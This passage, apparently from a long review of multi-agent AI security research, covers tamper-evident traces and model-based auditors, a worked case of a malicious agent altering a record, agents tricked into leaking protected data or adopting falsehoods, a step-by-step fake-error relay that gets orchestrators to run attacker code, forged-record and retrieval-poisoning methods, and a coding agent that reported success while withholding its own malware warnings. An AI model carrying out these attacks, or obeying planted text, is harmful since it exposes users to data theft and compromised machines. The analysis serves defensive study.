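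- A message that carries an honest agent's signature is one that the agent wrote, and it follows the same message as when the agent signed it. Otherwise somebody has forged a signature or found two texts with the same fingerprint.
- An agent that signed two different messages for the same step of the same task is malicious, because an honest agent accepts each step only once.
- If one agent rejects another's message over a bad signature, at least one of the two is malicious.
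- If the task misses its deadline, at least one of the two agents at the end of the longest valid trace is malicious.

In the last two cases the auditor can't tell which agent is to blame, because the sender may have sent rubbish or the receiver may be lying about what arrived. Both proofs also assume that messages between honest agents always get through. On a real network, a lost connection could put two honest agents under suspicion. Laws and colleagues suggest counting how often each agent appears in a flagged pair, since a malicious agent would appear repeatedly.

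### Three agents and an altered record

Suppose Ana wants to know whether it is safe to pay a printing company in advance. Her question goes to a register agent, which looks up companies. It finds that the company has filed for insolvency, records this and asks a news agent to look for recent reports. The news agent is supposed to pass everything to a report agent, which writes the answer, but it secretly works for the printing company.

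Without the protocol, the news agent changes "has filed for insolvency" to "has no insolvency filing", and the report agent has no way to notice. With the protocol, the news agent has three options:

| The news agent's move | What the checks find | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the register agent's finding | The register agent's signature no longer fits the text | The news agent and the report agent |
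| It deletes the register agent's message and links its own to Ana's | Ana addressed her message to the register agent, but the next message comes from the news agent | The news agent, which signed the false step |
| It leaves the record alone and adds that the printer has since withdrawn the filing | Nothing | Nobody, unless someone questions the content |

The first move fails because the report agent rejects the trace. Ana gets no answer from that run, but she doesn't get a false one either. The report agent shares the blame because it could have damaged the record itself to frame the news agent. A sensible attacker would choose the third move, because the protocol proves that the news agent made the statement but can't show that the statement is false.

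All this assumes that malicious agents don't work together. Suppose the news agent is honest and discovers the insolvency, but the register agent and the report agent both work for the printer. The news agent sends its finding to the report agent. The register agent then signs a second version of its own message, addressed directly to the report agent, which bases the final answer on that version. Ana receives a trace with valid signatures and unbroken links, but with no record that the news agent took part.

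An auditor could still uncover this by asking every allowed agent for its copy of the trace. The news agent would hand over the first version of the register agent's message, and the two versions together would prove the register agent's guilt, but not the report agent's. But no one will ask unless Ana suspects something. A single agent that handles the task twice could use the same trick to cut out the steps in between. Laws and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can detect such forks but can't prevent them.

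### What the 98% figure measures

The second half of the auditor, a language model, checks valid traces for false statements. It receives a summary of each step, without the cryptographic data, and classifies one agent as malicious. Laws and colleagues report that the auditor as a whole correctly attributes 98% of attacks.

That number is how often the auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent, averaged over the 13 attacks. For four of the attacks, the signature checks caught every case during the run but named two agents, one of them innocent. Counting each such pair as half right lowers the average to 83%. For the other nine attacks, the model named a single agent. It was right 83% of the time when the attack was false intermediate results, 92% when it was sending work to the weakest agent, and at least 99% for the rest. A random guess among four agents would be right 25%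 of the time, so the model clearly finds evidence in the traces.

The model is also told that exactly one agent is an adversary, which makes the task easier, and that it should name one even if none is obviously malicious. A model that follows these instructions will always accuse an innocent agent when a trace contains no attack. The researchers tested no such traces, so they report no false-alarm rate alongside the 98%.

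They defend the design by arguing that a user would call the auditor only after something had gone wrong. Research on failures of multi-agent systems usually makes the same assumption. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), for example, formally defines the search for a culprit only for runs that someone has already judged faulty. Other designs don't force the model to name a culprit. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) let it return an empty list when it can't confidently identify anyone.

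However, a user's suspicion is a poor test for an attack. With no attacker present, the GPT-6.1 Sol groups got 9% of their answers wrong and the Qwen groups 62%. A user who called the auditor after each wrong answer would have seen it accuse an honest agent every time. By contrast, while the malicious agent was stealing everything in every peer's memory, GPT-6.1 Sol groups still answered 90% of tasks correctly and took only 1.3 times as long, so the user would have had no reason to call the auditor.

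Running an auditor on every task would solve the second problem, but it could also raise many false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests an auditor that may answer "benign". On recorded workplace tasks, mostly with a single agent working among simulated colleagues, the auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. If 1 task in 100 involved an attack, an auditor with these rates would catch about 82 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 tasks and raise about 1,170 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

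Zhang and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate to 5.9% by using simple rules to choose which actions the model examines, but detection fell to 72.8%. On another part of their data, the same settings flagged 24.2% of safe runs. They also saw no false alarms in two small multi-agent simulations, but each had only ten harmless runs, so the true rate could still be well over 10%. None of those runs included a legitimate but sensitive operation, which an auditor would be most likely to flag by mistake.

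Laws and colleagues reused traces from their attacks on the unprotected system in these tests, so the attackers had no reason to hide from an auditor either. The signature checks stopped the padding attack and the self-appointed coordinator, for example, because both edited the user's original task. An attacker who knew the protocol could put the same text into the remaining work, which it is allowed to write. The signature checks would not catch this, so the model would have to judge the text.

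### Do several attackers steal more than one?

Attackers who cooperate could defeat part of the trace protocol, but they have no obvious advantage over a lone attacker in persuading a peer to give up its data. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared one attacker with four, using 24 workplace scenarios in healthcare, law, finance and software, such as a hospital chat about failed referrals. The victim agent could look up a record with five protected fields, including a name and a date of birth, and had an explicit policy never to post them in the chat.

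The attackers posed as colleagues and used one of seven approaches, such as claiming urgency or offering to swap details. The group of four attackers had a private channel for planning, and a separate model chose which of them spoke next. Both sides had 200,000 tokens per run, and the group's private planning counted against its limit. Each victim model faced a single attacker in 168 runs and the group in another 168. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the victim posted at least one protected field and, for single-attacker runs, how often it looked up protected data at all.

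| Victim model | Leaked to one attacker | Leaked to four | Looked up data, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 95.2 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9 | 44.6 | 95.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 64.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The single attacker did at least as well as the group against every model. It also got more at once. Nemotron's first leak revealed an average of 85% of the protected fields to the single attacker, compared with 68% to the group. The choice of victim model affected the results far more than the number of attackers.

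The equal budget partly explains this. Every model call counts the whole conversation so far against the budget, so four attackers and a scheduler use up their tokens quickly. Real attackers may not care about token use. The rules also barred the attackers from inventing emergencies or claiming authority that the scenario didn't give them, and extra identities may be most useful for faking authority. In the tests by Microsoft Research, three fake accounts wrote to agents about a made-up audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One that heard from all three within eight seconds listed five of its private correspondents and summarised each conversation. Some agents refused, and one of them objected that several accounts making the same claim didn't prove their authority. The test didn't include a single fake auditor for comparison, so it doesn't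 show how much the extra accounts helped.

GLM 5.2's 0.6% looks reassuring until one considers that an attacker can start again. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after 115 attempts and 90% after 383. If each attempt used its full token budget, 115 attempts would use 23 million tokens. An automated attacker could run them all in parallel.

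The 0.6% comes from one leak in 168 runs, so the true rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.015% to 3.3%, which means an attacker might need anywhere from 21 to 4,600 attempts for an even chance of a leak. The attempts also may not be independent. A particular victim with a particular record might never leak it, or might leak it every time once the attacker finds the right approach. GLM's only leak came when the attacker steered the victim into recommending disclosure as the next step. Muse Glimmer's result of no leaks has the same limits, and Farajidizaji and colleagues note that zero leaks in 336 runs can't rule out a rate of about 1%.

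GLM looked up the protected data in nearly two-thirds of its runs against a single attacker, and after that only the model's judgement kept the data out of the chat. The researchers conclude that a written policy alone isn't enough. They recommend work on limiting which fields an agent can fetch and on checking its outgoing messages. Limiting repeated requests would also help if attackers can't come back under new names.

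### What the honest agents came to believe

A malicious agent can also affect what its peers think, and their messages may not reveal it. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three agents kept insisting on a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each honest agent the question in a separate call that the other agents never saw. They used six models and 143 questions from three collections, chosen so that the false answer rarely came up beforehand.

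Without an attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended up with the false answer. That rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. On average, the nine honest agents gave each other little protection. A single honest agent paired with an attacker ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in the full group on the same questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group's effect varied widely by model. GPT-OSS 120B's rate fell from 83.3% when alone with an attacker to 45.9% in the group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 46.7% to 70.7%.

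Honest agents passed on the false answer. In runs with three attackers, an agent that hadn't yet adopted it had a 9% chance of doing so in the next round if no honest peer had, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false one in only 62% of their messages.

The attackers' influence was much less visible in the discussion than in the agents' private answers. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In the discussion about van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam, one agent privately gave his birthplace as "Orchies" both before and after a round in which it told the group only that it found the disagreement interesting.

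The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion, so they might have been just reporting what the group had said. To check, Huang and colleagues returned to a sample of the saved conversations and asked each agent for its own view. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives with the last five rounds of discussion in its context window, and that answer might change once those rounds are gone. The honest agents also could not look anything up and were not warned that another agent might be lying.

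A signed trace would have preserved every message in these discussions but would not have shown most of the damage, because when an agent's private answer was false, it openly endorsed that answer only about a third of the time. Asking agents for their private answers would reveal more, but firms that keep their agents' workings secret may not allow it. The agents would also have to be asked early, since about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round.

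Choosing a more accurate model may not help. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS 120B and Tencent's HY3 both answered 85% correctly at the start. Under pressure from three attackers, GPT-OSS abandoned 80% of its correct answers, while HY3 abandoned only 25%.

Agents can be trained to resist a malicious peer, at least when its attack is a known one. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes a malicious agent that learns to predict how its honest peers will react and plans its messages accordingly. In a group debate and a game about agreeing on a number, this attack was more effective and harder to spot than the others tested. Training the honest agents on examples of it largely removed its effect and that of the strongest earlier persuasion attack. But when agents are run independently, each operator would have to train its own, and Ana can't check which operators have done so.

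## A forged record that a strong model catches and its cheaper sub-agent passes on

A falsehood can also spread among agents that are all honest and work for the same person. Suppose Ana's assistant has a cheaper agent search her files and acts on that agent's short summary. Someone who plants a forged document in the files has to fool only the cheaper agent, because the assistant never opens the document. The assistant normally has good reason to trust the summary.

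### How a relay makes a stranger's text credible

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that hostile content gains credibility when one agent passes it to another. They attacked AutoGen, MetaGPT and a third toolkit, CrewAI. The simplest version of the attack runs as follows:

1. The user asks what is in a file, such as a saved email attachment.
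2. The orchestrator gives the job to a sub-agent that reads files.
3. The file begins with a fake error message, which claims that access is denied and that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. The rest of the file is program code. The sub-agent reports the error.
4. The orchestrator takes the error for a real one and tells another sub-agent to run the file.
5. The code opens a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the user's computer.

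An orchestrator gets two kinds of information from a sub-agent: the content it asked for and reports on the sub-agent's progress, including errors. It uses the reports to decide what to do next, and much of its value comes from working around errors. But both kinds arrive as text from the same sub-agent, so a sentence an attacker wrote in a file can look like the sub-agent's own error report. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's request.

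In the main test, a web page led the system to download and open such a file. Averaged over four models of the time, the attack succeeded in roughly 45–64% of runs, depending on the toolkit and its orchestrator, though the rates for the individual models point to somewhat higher averages. Three prompt injections from earlier research almost never worked. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of cases when the request came through the web page.

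The attack still resembles ordinary prompt injection, because the fake error contains a planted instruction to run a file. The baselines did not include the same fake error shown to a single agent with all the tools, so the figures don't separate the effect of the relay from the effect of better wording.

Warnings could also get lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

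In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack in another toolkit, Google's Agent Development Kit. In the basic demonstration in its *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page gets the web-reading agent to pass code to an agent that can run it. Another demonstration adds a model that checks web content for attacks, but the attacker gets past it by putting the instruction in the link itself, which the model doesn't check. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that the attack can also work in another toolkit.

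Trail of Bits recommends attaching to every input a record of its source, and extending that record each time an agent passes the input on. Ordinary code, independent of any model, could then use the record to block steps such as running a program on instructions from a web page.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to testing the relay by itself. They sent 18 models a command that installs malware, using three routes. Seventeen models ran it when it came in the user's prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models refused the command in the document but ran it when it came from the other agent.

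The count favors the attacker because it includes any model that ran the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of that role as much as because of any special trust in peer agents.

### A forgery with two flaws

All these attacks work by asking an agent to do something. An attacker can also use a false statement, with no request. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added a few words to a single page and got research agents to cite them. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) study which agent in a system has to believe false statements in a store of files for an attack to work.

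The test uses 180 short passages about invented people and events. One passage says that one person designed the "Velra compact" and another surveyed a nearby road, and the model is asked who designed the compact. No model can know the answer from its training, and because both names appear in the passage, spotting a familiar name isn't enough to answer correctly.

In the basic set-up, the record with the right answer sits in a folder with other genuine files and one forgery. An attacker needs no special access for this, only a way to write a file where an agent will read it. Wang and Mannby used six kinds of forgery:

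| Forgery | What the attacker adds |
|---|---|
| Correction | A notice that the earlier record has been amended |
| Gloss | A note, signed with a senior archivist's title, that people have misread the record |
| Volume | Several more sources that repeat the false version |
| Stacked | All of the above, as five documents in a store of 35 files |
| Clean correction | The correction without the two flaws described below |
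| Injection | An explicit instruction to the reader |

Except for the clean correction, each forged record has two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It is dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrects, and it has no accession line, the entry an archive makes when it takes in a document. Every genuine record has one. The researchers chose these flaws in advance and did not adjust them to any model.

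They ran the test on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. They left the products' code unmodified but forced the orchestrators to delegate. They removed the Claude Code orchestrator's tools for reading files, leaving only the tool that starts a sub-agent. Codex doesn't allow this, so they instructed its orchestrator to delegate and checked each run. They also built a small system, about 200 lines long, so that they could control every part.

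A run counts as a failure if the system answers correctly when the store contains no forged record but gives the forged answer when it contains one.

### Reading alone and reading through a sub-agent

The table gives the number of failures on the 180 facts. A dash means that Wang and Mannby report no such run.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker reader | Strong model with equal reader |
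|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, clean correction | 180 | – | 180 | – |

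The top three rows show the main result. When Opus 5 read the stacked store itself, it accepted the forgery once in 180 attempts. When Haiku read the store for it, it gave the forged answer 75 times (42%). Codex's failures rose from 0 to 44 on the gloss.

Two controls make it unlikely that delegation alone causes the failures. Neither product failed in 180 attempts on a store without forgeries, where they would also have failed if delegation simply garbled the facts. When the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, the failures almost disappeared.

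The researchers' own system showed the same pattern on the volume forgery, with older models. Three orchestrators never failed in 540 attempts when they read the documents themselves. They failed in 11 of 540 attempts when equally strong sub-agents did the reading, and in 553 of 900 when weaker ones did. The effect also appeared in small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, where the orchestrator alone never failed in 59 attempts and the system with a weaker reader failed in 32 of 60.

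The runs still differ in the task the reader is given. A model that reads the store itself has to choose between two names, while an orchestrator that delegates writes its own brief and usually asks for a summary of the files. Wang and Mannby could give both readers the same brief only in their own system, because neither commercial product let them rewrite it. When they repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two outcomes disagreed 13% of the time, so a gap as small as the one between 20 and 22 failures isn't evidence of a real difference.

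### Where a careful reader makes no difference

The lower rows of the table show cases where delegation made little difference. Codex's strong model accepted the correction 172 times out of 180 when it read the notice itself, so delegating the reading could hardly raise the rate. Without the two flaws, the correction fooled both products nearly every time, whichever model read it. Repeating the falsehood in several documents never fooled Codex, with or without a weaker reader, although it worked very well against the researchers' own system. Delegation increases the risk when a forgery has flaws that the orchestrator would notice and the sub-agent doesn't.

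Wang and Mannby stress that strong orchestrators reading alone failed only twice in 1,080 attempts, but that total covers the combinations in which those orchestrators did well. Across the full results, excluding the clean corrections, which had no flaw to notice, orchestrators reading alone failed in 331 of 1,980 attempts, or 17%. A strong reader helps a great deal against some forgeries and hardly at all against others, and the forgeries it helps against differ from product to product.

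Explicit instructions to the agent reading a file failed everywhere the researchers tried them. This fits the low success rates that Ye and colleagues measured for standard planted commands. It suggests that models have become much better at refusing orders in files than at doubting statements in them. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim about the code with a single search.

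Users may also pair a strong model with a cheaper sub-agent less often than the paper implies. Wang and Mannby say that each product starts the cheaper sub-agent by default. However, at the beginning of July 2026, Anthropic stopped using Haiku to run Explore, Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for searching files (Anthropic, 2026). Explore now uses the main session's model, up to Opus, so a session on the more powerful Fable may still get a slightly weaker sub-agent, depending on how the user connects. In Codex, too, a sub-agent inherits the main agent's model unless someone chooses another, and in most settings Codex starts a sub-agent only when the user or a project's instructions ask for it.

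Both companies nevertheless encourage using cheaper sub-agents. Anthropic lists sending tasks to models like Haiku as a way to control costs. OpenAI recommends Terra, the weaker reader in this experiment, for exploration, read-heavy scans, and reviewing large files. A company that follows this advice would be using the same setup that failed here.

### What the summary leaves out

Sub-agents exist partly to keep clutter away from the orchestrator. OpenAI's *Subagents* advises having them return summaries instead of raw output, so that search results and logs don't bury the useful information. When a sub-agent summarizes a forged record, the details it drops as clutter include the signs of forgery, such as the date and the absence of an accession line.

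Claude Code lets researchers see the sub-agent's report to the orchestrator. In the stacked test, Opus remarked on the forgery's missing provenance all 180 times it opened the file itself. Haiku mentioned this in 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the forged answer after 54 of the 84 reports that left the problem out (64%) and after 21 of the 96 that mentioned it (22%).

Haiku's omission of the warning therefore can't fully explain why Opus accepted the forgery. Opus rejected it almost every time after reading the file itself, but accepted it more than a fifth of the time when Haiku's report contained the same warning. A remark in the middle of a summary that a line is missing is probably easier to overlook than the gap in the document itself.

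The gloss results weaken the explanation further. Haiku dropped the warning even more often there, in 125 of 180 reports, but failures were not clearly more common after those reports (13%) than after the others (7%). The warnings were also not randomly assigned, so Haiku may have left them out mainly for the most convincing forgeries, which would have fooled Opus more often anyway.

The orchestrator also checks less when it delegates. In the stacked test, the Claude Code orchestrator averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. For the gloss, the averages were 4.7 and 2.5. Wang and Mannby suggest that once an orchestrator has a finished report, nothing leads it to compare the forgery with the genuine record, although it could. That would also explain the code repository result, since checking there is so easy that agents do it anyway.

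The researchers are right to call this a hypothesis. Some of the drop is built into the experiment, since an orchestrator without file tools can't open files. Delegation also changes what the orchestrator sees, so a count of tool calls can't show which change matters. To find out, the researchers would have to keep the sub-agent and either force or forbid a single look at the original record, which they have not done.

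### The same words by another route

If a relay adds credibility, models should accept the same text more often when it comes from a trusted source. Wang and Mannby gave models character-for-character identical copies of a forged report. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 attempts (85%) when it came back as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer agent. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) describes a similar effect inside a code project. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file as when it was in a code or data file.

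In a larger comparison of 18 models, Wang and Mannby put all the material in the prompt, so there were no files to search. They presented the falsehood either in a forged document or as a peer's unsupported claim. The table shows how often five of the models gave up a correct answer.

| Model | Forged document | Peer's assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
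| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 13% |

Across all 18 models, those that resisted assertions best tended to accept forged documents most readily (the rank correlation between the two rates is −0.76). Preferring documents to assertions is usually sensible, but it becomes a weakness when the document is false and the model cannot check it against anything else. An orchestrator that receives a sub-agent's report is in much the same position, and the strongest models may be the most likely to accept the report as evidence.

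This helps explain why Opus 5 resisted forgery much better in the file store than it did here. In the store, it could read the genuine record and find the flaws in the forged one. Its resistance depended on what it could see, so a test in which the model does its own searching will not show how it behaves when another agent searches instead.

### Three agents in a row

Wang and Mannby next tested whether an error would survive another hand-over. In a simulated chain, an attacker tried to persuade a worker agent that the false answer was correct. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that writes the final answer from other agents' reports. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original passage.

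Five models from three companies were each tested as the aggregator. With an honest worker, they made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model.

The figure reflects how little information the aggregators had. Each saw only one report, so rejecting it would have been a guess, as it would be for a human manager who reads only a summary of a summary. When the aggregators also received the original passage, they made no errors in 780 runs, even though the workers were fooled as badly as before.

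### Is the system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby draw that conclusion, and it is a useful warning to anyone who tests only the orchestrator. Using a stronger reader nearly eliminated the failures, while changing the orchestrator could make very little difference. In Wang and Mannby's own system, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 98 of the 180 facts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 97 when both relied on GPT-4o mini to read for them.

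The results don't support the conclusion as a general rule. On the gloss, the combined system did fail about as often as the weaker model alone. But on the stacked forgery, Haiku alone failed 136 times and the system with Haiku as its reader failed 75 times, roughly halfway between the counts for its two models alone.

The system also failed on different facts from Haiku working alone. It got wrong 42% of the facts that Haiku had missed and 41% of those that Haiku had answered correctly. If the system had simply passed on its weakest member's mistakes, the first figure would be much higher than the second. Some of the mismatch must come from variation between runs, and some may come from the different briefs. Testing Haiku alone would have given a developer a rough indication that the system was at risk, but would not have shown which facts it would get wrong.

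It also isn't obvious which agent is weakest. The worst reader in the researchers' own system was gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model. Opus 4.6 failed 148 times when it used that reader, compared with 118 times when it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older and generally less capable model. In the comparison of 18 models, the newest and strongest were the easiest to fool with a forged document. An agent that resists one kind of falsehood can still be fooled by another, and a weak agent that only edits the final text may never see the forgery.

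Wang and Mannby put it better elsewhere in the paper, where they say that the best predictor of failure is whether the deciding agent has the original evidence in front of it. This fits the results for the aggregators, but it fits those for the equal readers less well, since an orchestrator with an equal reader didn't see the evidence either and still rarely failed. Codex's 172 failures on the correction show that seeing the evidence isn't always enough. A system needs at least one careful reader of the original record, and what that reader notices has to reach the deciding agent.

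### Giving the deciding agent the source

In a test of 13 models, all but one resisted every attempt at persuasion when they could read the original passage. Another agent posed as an expert, cited a source and argued for the false answer. Haiku 4.5 gave in on 112 of the 180 facts when the passage was hidden, but on none when it was in view. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave in on half even with the passage in view. Even a weak model can reject a false claim about a text it can read, but it has more trouble with a forged record, because then the texts contradict each other.

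For forged records, Wang and Mannby compared three remedies in a real file store, with 40 runs each.

| Remedy | Failures in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 |
| A warning that the store may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

All three helped, but 40 runs are too few to rank them. With one failure in 40, the true failure rate could be between almost zero and about 13%. The plain warning did at least as well as the quotation, which was unexpected under the researchers' theory that contact with the source is what matters. The warning also adds by far the least overhead of the three, since it is one sentence in a prompt.

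A warning could also make an agent reject genuine corrections, which are common in archives, company records and mailboxes. Wang and Mannby do not report how a warned agent treats those. If Ana's printer really has changed banks, an assistant that distrusts every amendment will keep paying the old account. A fair test would mix genuine corrections with forged ones and count how often the agent rejects the genuine ones as well as how often it accepts the forged ones.

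Having the orchestrator read every file would lose the savings from using a cheaper sub-agent. As a compromise, the sub-agent can search and return the names of the relevant files, and the orchestrator can open only the few that decide the answer. Before paying an invoice, Ana's assistant would then read both the notice about the new account and the older record it supposedly replaces. For this to work, the sub-agent must report conflicting files as well as the one it relies on.

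Reading the source also exposes the orchestrator to planted instructions, as happened to Copilot and Cline's triage agent. Ana would be safer if the agent that compares the records could not also make the payment.

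## Poisoned web pages and poisoned memory

Wang and Mannby put their forged records in folders that the agent had to search. On the open web, an attacker must first get the agent to find the false page. To influence later tasks, the attacker must also get the agent to store the falsehood and recall it at the right moment. Security researchers use "retrieval poisoning" for planting content in a source that an agent searches, and "memory poisoning" for planting it in what the agent keeps between tasks.

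### The two conditions

Many systems search a document store the way Ravia supposed Copilot does, by comparing the vector of each text with the vector of the question. Only the k texts with the highest similarity scores go into the model's context window.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what this means for an attacker who wants a particular false answer to a particular question. The poisoned text has to meet two conditions:

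1. Retrieval: the text must be among the k highest-scoring texts for that question.
2. Generation: a model that reads the text must give the attacker's answer.

The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question scores very high but doesn't lead a model to the false answer, while an article that would do so may score too low to enter the context. Zou and colleagues therefore build the text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means concatenation. S gets the text retrieved, and I contains the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S.

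Suppose a research agent looks up whether a printing company called Marlow delivers on time, with k = 5. The six most similar genuine texts score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68, and all of them report late deliveries. The company wants the agent to answer that Marlow always delivers on time.

| What Marlow plants | Score | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive article about its new machines and drivers | 0.70 | Five genuine texts |
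| A text that only repeats the question | 0.97 | The repeated question and four genuine texts |
| The question, followed by the false claim | 0.90 | The false claim and four genuine texts |
| Five versions of the question with the false claim | 0.86–0.90 | Five false claims |

The size of the store hardly matters, because Marlow only has to beat the fifth-best genuine text, at 0.71. The third row also shows a limit of the analysis. Zou and colleagues test the generation condition by giving the model only the poisoned text, so a text can meet both conditions and still be outweighed by four genuine reports that contradict it. This can't happen in the last row, where no genuine reports remain.

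Zou's team planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, though the attacker could neither inspect nor query the retriever. Five earlier attack methods succeeded less than 70% of the time.

### Fewer texts and newer models

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one planted text per question instead of five, which makes it easier to carry out unnoticed. It can present the false answer as an update, so that the genuine texts seem out of date. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared this with other single-text attacks on eight models, again with k = 5. On GPT-5.5, the false update succeeded for 69–91% of questions, depending on the question set, compared with 30–46% for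 a plain false claim in the style of PoisonedRAG. Codex's strong model was similarly vulnerable to correction notices in Wang and Mannby's file store.

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The bluntest attack, a direct assertion, succeeded 36–59% of the time on GPT-4o and 91–99% on GPT-5.2. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose judging separately whether the model mentions the false answer and whether it endorses it.

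Tests can also exaggerate the threat by leaving out parts of a normal search system. A retriever compares separately computed vectors for the question and each text. Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate text together to rank the candidates better. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on harmless texts only and appended the question to every candidate, which removed the advantage that a planted text gets from containing it. With Llama 3 8B answering, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to between 31.6% and 34.8%, and the success rate of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to under 5%. The team then wrote an attack on rerankers that changes about 1% of the planted text, character by character, to raise its rank. They report that it works well even with a single document.

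*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the usual question sets. The 97% success rate is therefore best read as proof that the attack can work, because the rate in any real system depends on its reranker, its model and the genuine texts that compete with the planted one.

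### Thirteen words on a popular page

All these attacks require the attacker to have write access to the store and to know the question. Zhang and colleagues' attack on research agents, mentioned earlier in connection with forged records, requires neither. A deep-research agent turns a user's question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. An outsider can't predict its exact searches, but for many topics they keep returning the same few pages that anyone can edit, such as Reddit threads. One YouTube video turned up for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

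The attacker asks a search engine about a topic, notes which editable pages keep appearing in the results, and adds a short recommendation to one of them. The page already ranks well, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything else to get the recommendation retrieved.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics. Their software sat between the agents and the search engine, so nothing on the live web changed. It added about 13 words to the target page's search snippet, but only when an agent's own search had returned that page. The words promoted a product or business that doesn't exist.

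| Share of all runs, one page altered | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted content, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats this. In the detailed results, however, 38–51% is the share of reports that named the invented item, counting only runs in which the agent had received the altered text.

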